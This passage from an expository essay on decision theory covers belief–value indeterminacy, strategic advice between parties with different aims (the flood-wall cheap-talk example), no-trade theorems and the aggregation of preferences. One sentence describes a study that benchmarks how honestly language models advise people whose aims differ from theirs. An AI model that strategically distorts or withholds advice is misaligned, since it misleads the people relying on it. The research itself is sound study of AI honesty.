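| Right, to the bandits | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Left, to the swamp | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |
| Right, to the village | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |

With the original numbers, going left has a utility of 1/4 and going right −1/4. With the new ones, the utilities are 2/7 and −2/9, so she goes left in both cases. But her beliefs are very different. Originally, her choice of path was no evidence about which world she was in. With the new numbers, the world with the golden city has a probability of 2/7 if she goes left and 2/3 if she goes right, as though her choice were evidence about where the roads lead.

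Demski admits that this correlation is weird but thinks that it follows from the theory's axioms and that axioms like Savage's rule it out only by cheating. One reader of the post replied that a traveller has ruled out the new numbers if she believes her choice has no bearing on which world she is in. The reply is right if her belief counts as evidence in its own right. It doesn't help anyone who accepts only her preferences as evidence, because both descriptions fit her preferences.

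Her preferences determine her probabilities in one case, when her utilities have no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make 1 + c × U(A) negative for some proposition A, so c must be 0, and her utilities can change only in scale. When the utilities are limited, the wider their range, the closer c must be to 0. If they lie between −1 and 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1. If they lie between −1,000 and 1,000, c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and the probability of a proposition with a utility of 1 can change by at most 0.1 per cent of its value.

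It is hard to say whether anyone's preferences are like this. Broome observes that Jeffrey gave an exact condition for such preferences, but that its intuitive meaning is obscure. An unbounded scale does not necessarily mean that anything is extremely desirable, since the formulas can turn some scales with an upper limit into scales without one.

Some probabilities stay the same under every permitted change. If Ann would be neither pleased nor sorry to learn that A is true, U(A) is 0 and her probability for A does not change. Tsakas's method also relies on propositions in which a person has no stake. Only the probabilities of things people hope for or fear are open to reinterpretation.

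### What Demski and others concluded

Demski credits the geometric form of the result to Scott Garrabrant and the observation behind it to a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. In this form, each proposition is an arrow on a graph, with a horizontal length equal to its probability and a height equal to its probability times its utility. The steeper the arrow, the better the proposition. When A and B are mutually exclusive, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. Rotating all the arrows together changes their probabilities and utilities but preserves their order by steepness, as long as no probability becomes negative.

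Demski took this to suggest that probability and utility are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". On this view, he found it somewhat more natural to think of a probability as measuring how much someone cares about what happens in a particular world. He later said that much of the point, for him, was that we can describe a person as having an expected value for everything she might consider without assuming that those values come from a utility function.

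Readers compared this to the *risk-neutral probabilities* that traders use to price financial products. Suppose a bond pays either $100 or nothing and sells for $95, ignoring interest. Its buyers may care only about the average payout and think there is a 5 per cent chance of default. Or they may think the chance is 2 per cent, but value money about 2.6 times as much when such bonds default as when they don't, perhaps because defaults happen in recessions. The price fits both explanations, but someone could check how often similar bonds have defaulted. If the answer is 2 per cent, the buyers who believed 5 were wrong, while those who valued money more in a recession made no mistake. The analogy therefore shows that a price alone cannot separate beliefs from values, but not that there is no difference between them.

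### "Unlikely" and "unimportant"

Hanson makes a similar point when he defends common priors in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. He accepts that we can always describe people as having a common prior if we change their utilities to match. But we can just as easily describe them as having different priors, so changing the utilities supports neither side. He argues that we aren't free to do either if saying that an event is unlikely means something different from saying that we care less about what happens if it occurs.

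This reply is convincing in ordinary cases. Hanson's two astronomers disagree about whether the universe is infinite. We could rewrite their utilities so that they agree completely about the universe, but one cares more about what happens if it is infinite. Neither would recognise this as a description of their argument, and both would think a better telescope was relevant to it. But the reply shows only that beliefs and values are different. It does not help an observer tell which of them explains a particular bet.

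The obvious way to separate people's beliefs from their values is to ask them what they believe, and the dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis already rely on people announcing their probabilities. If the wife says that her husband has a 10 per cent chance of recovering, she gives evidence about her beliefs that her insurance choices did not provide. She could be lying or mistaken about what she believes, but people can also bet carelessly.

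Paying the wife to be accurate would not make her report more reliable. Economists often offer a reward that shrinks with the square of the error, because someone who values money equally whatever happens then does best to report her true probability. The wife values money 81 times as much if her husband recovers as if he doesn't, so she would do best to report 90 per cent, the same wrong figure her insurance choices suggested. Tsakas says almost all the standard methods of eliciting beliefs have this problem. An unpaid answer might be more honest, and we could compare it with the reasons she gives and with her past forecasts about other patients.

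Whether such evidence is admissible depends on which idea is fundamental. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the orthodox view as taking preferences to be fundamental and deriving probabilities and utilities from them. He offers an alternative but says he has no decisive argument against the orthodox view. One of Demski's readers similarly preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who based probability on consistency conditions for beliefs before bringing in decisions. Several pairs of probabilities and utilities fit Ann's preferences, but on either alternative this shows only that her preferences are incomplete evidence about her beliefs and values.

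### If the split is only a convention

Even if there is nothing to a person's probabilities beyond her choices, much of the claim about values still holds, because the rescaling can change how much a whole state counts but not how she compares outcomes within a single state.

Ann and Ben disagree about whether to build a dam, though both put the chance of a flood at 0.2. The valley is worth 10 units to her and 30 to him. If a flood comes, the dam leaves Ann 90 units better off and Ben 70. If no flood comes, it leaves her 10 units worse off and him 30. Ann's expected gain if there is a flood is 0.2 × 90 = 18, and her expected loss otherwise is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Someone with Ben's values who put the chance of a flood at about 0.49 would have the same ratio of expected gain to expected loss. If we could observe only whether each of them wanted the dam, we could explain their disagreement by saying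 that they had the same values and different beliefs about the flood.

But suppose the year ends without a flood, everybody knows it, and a developer offers to buy the valley. If a unit of utility is worth $1,000 to each of them, Ann would sell for anything over $10,000 and Ben only for more than $30,000. Different beliefs about the flood can't explain this gap, because they both know there wasn't one. The same is true of the earlier case, in which Ben would refuse the dam even if a flood were certain. These are disagreements about values however we describe them, and the agreement theorems don't remove them.

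The claim is weaker when people differ in how much they care about whole states. Suppose Ann bets more heavily than Bob on state 1. If there is nothing more to beliefs and values than choices, nothing determines whether she thinks state 1 is more likely than he does or cares more about what happens in it, so nothing determines whether Aumann's theorem applies to their difference. If we adopted the convention that everyone has the same prior, Cowen and Hanson's conclusion that honest people should agree about facts would be much easier to defend. But it would also be much less informative, since most of what people now call factual disputes would count as differences in values.

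The theorem about decisions doesn't depend on the convention, because like-mindedness is a condition on choices, defined without probabilities or utilities. If the detectives Alice and Bob openly plan to arrest different people, and the theorem's other conditions hold, they are not like-minded. But we can't tell from the theorem whether they differ in their priors or in how much they mind arresting an innocent person.

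## What agents with shared beliefs and different values can settle

Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior and reason perfectly, but want different things. The dialogues that bring such people to agree about facts assume that they announce their real probabilities. When their aims differ, Bob may get more of what he wants by announcing a different probability.

### Advice from someone with different aims

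*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a decision maker can learn from a better-informed adviser with different aims. Its standard example can be adapted to a flood wall whose height Ann has to choose. Her ideal height depends on the river, and as far as she knows it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 centimetres. Bob has surveyed the river and knows Ann's ideal height, but he lives on the bank and always wants the wall higher than that by a fixed amount, b. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the height they get and the height they want. Ann knows b, and Bob can say anything he likes without penalty.

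If Ann believed every number Bob gave her, he would add b to the true figure and get the wall he wanted. If she subtracted b to correct for this, he would add 2b. So Ann cannot learn the exact figure from what Bob tells her.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose b is 10 centimetres, and Bob says only whether Ann's figure is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). Ann builds to the middle of the range, so she builds a wall of 15 centimetres if he says "low" and one of 65 if he says "high". If the figure is 25, Bob wants 35. Because 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is, he truthfully says "low". If the figure is exactly 30, he wants 40, which is halfway between the two walls, so he has no preference.

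At the cutoff, Bob must be indifferent between the two walls. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare derives the cutoff step by step. If heights are in metres and the cutoff is c, the two walls are c/2 and (c + 1)/2, and Bob's ideal at the cutoff, c + b, must lie halfway between them. This gives c = 1/2 − 2b. When b reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to 0 and there is no range left for "low" to describe, so if b is 1/4 or more, nothing Bob says can tell Ann anything.

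With more than two messages, the same condition applies at every cutoff, and Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighbouring ranges were equally long, Bob would exaggerate at the border between them. A longer upper range makes the higher wall too high even for him. The ranges must add up to 1, so j messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2j(j − 1)), which is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The table shows how quickly advice gets worse. Ann's typical error is the square root of her average squared error.

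| How much higher Bob wants the wall | Most messages Ann can believe | Ann's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 7 | 6 cm |
| 5 cm | 3 | 13 cm |
| 10 cm | 2 | 18 cm |
| 20 cm | 2 | 25 cm |
| 25 cm or more | none | 29 cm |

These are the best cases. No matter how small b is, there is also an equilibrium in which Ann ignores Bob, and Bob, knowing this, says the same thing whatever the river is like.

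This hurts Bob too. With b at 10 centimetres, if he could bind himself to tell the truth, the wall would always be 10 centimetres lower than he wanted. When he can only say "low" or "high", the wall typically misses his ideal by about 20 centimetres. Ann could do better by letting Bob build whatever he liked, since the wall would then always be 10 centimetres too high for her, which is better than her current typical error of 18. Letting him choose any height up to 90 centimetres would reduce her typical error to about 9, as long as she kept to the arrangement.

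None of this contradicts Aumann's theorem, because Bob's probabilities never become common knowledge.

When agents learn one fact together, it can also become harder for them to share another. In Jain and Roy's main story, a company's headquarters commissions a public forecast of demand and asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager wants a bigger division than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong, so a good forecast makes her advice less credible. In one of their examples, a fully accurate forecast lets the manager convey five distinctions after bad news and none after good news. Headquarters does better with a less accurate forecast that allows four after one report and two after the other.

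*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the limit on messages as a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose preferences differ from those of the person they advise. A model that conveys fewer distinctions than the limit may just be in a less informative equilibrium, but one that conveys many more is more open than any adviser could be in equilibrium.

### What makes honesty possible

Bob can lie without penalty, and Ann can't check what he tells her. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with the opposite extreme, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose Bob has a surveyor's certificate that he can hide but not forge. If the figure on it is 100, he shows it, because silence could only make Ann build lower. Ann then knows that silence means less than 100, so Bob also shows the certificate if the figure is 99, and so on down until silence means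 0. Ann therefore learns the figure, although Bob still wants a higher wall. This works only if she knows that he has a certificate. If he might not have one, he can hide a low figure by saying nothing.

Lying may also be possible but unpleasant or risky. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds an equilibrium that becomes fully informative when the penalty for lying is small but above zero. Suppose, for example, that a lie of d centimetres lowers Bob's payoff by k × d². He then exaggerates by b/k every time, and Ann subtracts b/k. If b is 10 and k is 1/2, he adds 20 centimetres. He stops there because another centimetre of lying would lower his payoff by as much as the extra height would raise it. Ann subtracts the 20 centimetres and learns the true height, even though every figure Bob gives is false. This requires a scale with no upper limit, because if Bob could not name a figure above 100,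 Ann could not tell the greatest heights apart.

If Ann will need Bob's advice again, she can threaten to ignore him forever once she catches him in a lie. This can keep him honest and let her build exactly what she wants, provided that the truth comes out later and Bob cares enough about the future. But if Bob did lie, both of them would be better off talking again than if she carried out the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study which arrangements survive when people can renegotiate in this way, and prove that Ann then cannot get close to her best outcome. In the flood-wall case, the efficient arrangements that survive have Bob telling the truth and Ann, in return, building somewhere between her ideal and his, though closer to her own. The further apart their ideals are, the worse she does, but she always does better than if she ignored him.

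### Trade after the gains run out

Differences in taste also let people benefit each other. If Ann has pears and prefers apples, and Bob has apples and prefers pears, they can swap. The no-trade theorem in Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) covers the case where people have already made every such swap and then each privately learn something new.

The theorem assumes that nobody likes risk for its own sake. It also assumes that the existing division of goods is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no deal, including one that depends on future events, could make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Finally, people must agree how likely each private signal would be, given the events that affect their goods and tastes, though they can want different things and give those events different prior probabilities. If it is then common knowledge that everyone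 is willing to accept a proposed trade, nobody expects to gain from it. If everyone strictly dislikes risk, they will not trade.

The proof uses the same region as Aumann's, the common-knowledge cell C. Suppose that everywhere in C, nobody expected to lose from the trade and somebody expected to gain. Before anyone learned anything, they could have signed a contract to make the trade if the state turned out to be in C and to do nothing otherwise. Averaged over everything they might learn, this contract would have benefited somebody and hurt nobody. But no such contract was possible under the existing division. The condition about signals matters because the contract might include side bets on the signals themselves. People who agree on the chances of those signals and dislike risk would like the average of the bets at least as much as the bets themselves.

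Milgrom and Stokey's example shows why people learn from each other's willingness to trade. Ann and Bob consider a one-dollar bet, which Ann wins if the harvest is good and Bob wins if it is poor. A crop report has five possible grades, and Ann and Bob each have partial information about the grade. The table gives the prior probability of each combination of grade and harvest.

| Grade | Good harvest | Poor harvest | Ann's cell | Bob's cell |
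|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | {1} |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {2, 3} |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | {4, 5} |

The grade is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest two-thirds likely, and Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a poor harvest two-thirds likely. Both like the bet. Ann seems to learn nothing from Bob's willingness to bet, because if the grade were 4, his own information would also lead him to like the bet. Bob can reason in the same way about Ann.

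Ann and Bob each also have to consider when the other would accept. At grade 1, Bob would know the grade and refuse. So if Ann's cell were {1, 2} and Bob accepted, she could infer that the grade was 2, where a good harvest has a chance of only one in four, and she would refuse. In the same way, Bob would refuse if his cell were {4, 5}. The bet can therefore go ahead only at grade 3, where the chances are even. Each had expected to win two times in three, but anyone who dislikes risk will turn down an even bet. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

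The theorem does not apply if new gains from trade appear. People will trade again if their tastes or needs change. They may also trade if the information lets someone put what is for sale to better use, as when a potter buys a field after learning that it contains clay.

### Compromise with shared beliefs

Ann and Bob can swap fruit, but they will get only one wall, so they need some way of weighing one person's wishes against the other's. Suppose that Ann, Bob and the group they form all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever Ann and Bob both are. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's.

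The group is indifferent between two options whenever Ann and Bob both are, so its utility for an option can depend only on their two utilities for it. If they toss a fair coin to choose between two options, then for Ann, Bob and the group, the utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two options. With a biased coin, it is a weighted average. The group's utility must therefore be a function of Ann's and Bob's utilities that preserves all such averages, and the only such functions are a fixed weight times her utility, plus a fixed weight times his, plus a constant.

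If Ann wants a wall of 40 centimetres and Bob wants 50, equal weights give a wall of 45, and three times as much weight for Ann gives 42.5. Every height between 40 and 50 is best for some choice of weights. No choice of weights makes 35 or 55 best, because both people would prefer 40 to 35 and 50 to 55. So the theorem rules out heights outside the range from 40 to 50 but doesn't settle which height within it to choose. Even "equal weights" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how to compare a unit of Ann's utility with a unit of Bob's, which is the problem Hammond found with Harsanyi's extended preferences.

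The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group need not maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. If Harsanyi's group gives their utilities equal weight, it is indifferent between giving Ann the dose and tossing a coin for it. Many people would think the coin toss fairer, but a group that preferred the toss to both of its possible outcomes would violate the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem.

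### Compromise when beliefs differ too

Compromise is much harder when people also disagree about the facts. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank several possible policies but doesn't know how to extract their probabilities. The insurer wants a ranking that a Bayesian could have and that respects every preference the experts share, but usually he can't have both. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that if two Bayesians differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the only Bayesian rankings that respect all their shared preferences are the two "autocratic" ones, which each copy one person's ranking.

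For example, Ann and Bob share a field. Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a wet summer, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Somebody proposes that Ann get the whole field if the summer is wet and Bob get it if it is dry. For each of them, getting the whole field is worth 10 units and getting none of it is worth −10. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 units, so both favour the proposal.

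Harsanyi's argument still works if we score each plan by Ann's expected utility, using her probabilities, and by Bob's, using his. The group's score must then be a weighted sum of the two. Suppose the weights are equal. Ann gives a wet summer a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so the group must weigh Ann's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's in a wet summer, and Bob's nine times as heavily as Ann's in a dry one. But a standard Bayesian has one utility function, which does not change with the weather. Other weights don't help, because Ann's influence relative to Bob's would still be 81 times as great in a wet summer as in a dry one. The group can therefore be a standard Bayesian only if either Ann or Bob gets no weight. Mongin notes that even this fails if the group must also favour any option that one expert prefers and no other expert opposes, because the expert with all the weight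 may be indifferent where another has a preference.

The difficulty disappears if Ann and Bob differ only in their probabilities or only in their utilities. If they have the same probabilities, the weights are the same in every summer, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they have the same utilities, the group can use those utilities and an average of their probabilities. The agreement theorems can therefore help with disputes about values, although they don't settle them. If Ann and Bob first agree about the weather, they can then look for a compromise that a single rational person could hold.

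One could instead let the group's utilities vary with the state. Mongin shows that the paradox then disappears, but one can no longer infer probabilities from preferences, which he thinks weakens Bayesianism. When he adds assumptions that make the probabilities recoverable, versions of the impossibility return. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reached a similar conclusion in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), showing that even when utilities can vary with the state and are identifiable, two Bayesians can find a Bayesian compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

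The AI researcher Andrew Critch dropped the requirement that the compromise resemble one Bayesian with fixed aims. In 2017 he considered a machine that acts for two people with different priors and different utility functions. He looked at policies that cannot be improved for one person without becoming worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs and utilities. He proved that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that shift over time. Each person's starting weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to what the machine has observed since.

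If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and treat the summers as independent, Ann's wishes count nine times as much as Bob's after one wet summer and 81 times as much after two. After one wet and one dry summer, their wishes count equally again. Bob accepts this at the start because he expects dry summers. After two wet ones he would like to renegotiate, so the machine has to be able to hold him to the agreement.

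It is doubtful that a group should always honour a shared preference of this kind. Ann and Bob both like the plan for the field only because each thinks the other is badly wrong about the weather. The plan is in effect a bet, and with a common prior they could not openly agree to it. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the conflict disappears if the group must respect shared preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then be Bayesian, using a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities, but it may reject the plan that both Ann and Bob want.

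### Whether rational people must be impartial about values

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, and one natural proposal is that nobody should favour her own side when choosing them. Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, argue that political liberals are committed to this. Like Cowen and Hanson, they think that Bayesians who keep disagreeing must be favouring their own judgment because it is their own. They apply the same idea to John Rawls's claim that citizens with different religious and moral views should justify basic political rules to one another with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. They conclude that a "Good Liberal" must not give her own values extra weight in public argument just because they are hers. If it is common knowledge that everyone is both a Good Liberal and a Good Bayesian, there can be no lasting, predictable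 disagreement about policy.

People would still want different things. A manufacturer could prefer a tariff that hurts his customers, and a libertarian and a socialist could think each other's ideals mistaken. But they would agree on which tariff, or how much redistribution, was the fairest compromise between everyone's interests and values.

Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, make a further argument against Rawls. He thought that reasonable people could disagree indefinitely about what makes a life good and still agree about justice, because questions about the good life are complicated and people's experiences differ. Bosworth and Taylor reply that these obstacles affect arguments about justice too, so ideal citizens who can overcome them there should also be able to overcome them in arguments about the good life. They also apply Hanson's question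 about origins to moral outlooks, and suggest giving more weight to outlooks that arose where people could speak and deliberate freely. The one defense of Rawls they find plausible treats claims about the good as partly *indexical*, so that their meaning depends on who makes them, as with "I am hungry."

Taylor and Bosworth accept that perfectly rational people can have different values, and they base impartiality about values on Rawls's idea of reasonableness. They are right to separate reasonableness from rationality. If Ann ignores Bob's glimpse of a passing car because it wasn't hers, her estimate is likely to be less accurate, and she wanted an accurate one. If she insists on a wall of 40 centimetres and ignores Bob's wish for 50, she gets the wall she wanted. She has made a mistake by her own standards only if she also cares about being fair to him. Impartiality about values is therefore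 itself a value, and Taylor and Bosworth's conclusion applies only to people who hold it.

Even people who accept impartiality may disagree about what it requires. A libertarian may think that counting everyone's views on redistribution equally already treats other people's property as open to a vote, while a socialist may think that anything less would be unfair. Each can sincerely call her own proposal impartial. Bosworth and Taylor recognise that this creates a regress, since people who can rationally agree to disagree about the good can do the same about the terms for setting that disagreement aside. They also allow that a reader might take their argument as a reason to reject impartiality, because reasonable people plainly do disagree about policy and so must sometimes be entitled to favour their own values.

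Someone who doesn't care about fairness still has a reason to compromise. Ann needs Bob's survey, and Kivinen and Kuzmics's result suggests that she will have to give his wishes some weight to keep him honest. But Bob gets that weight because he knows something she needs. A neighbour who would be flooded just as badly but had nothing to tell her would get none. If Ann were impartial, she would count the neighbour's wishes as much as Bob's.
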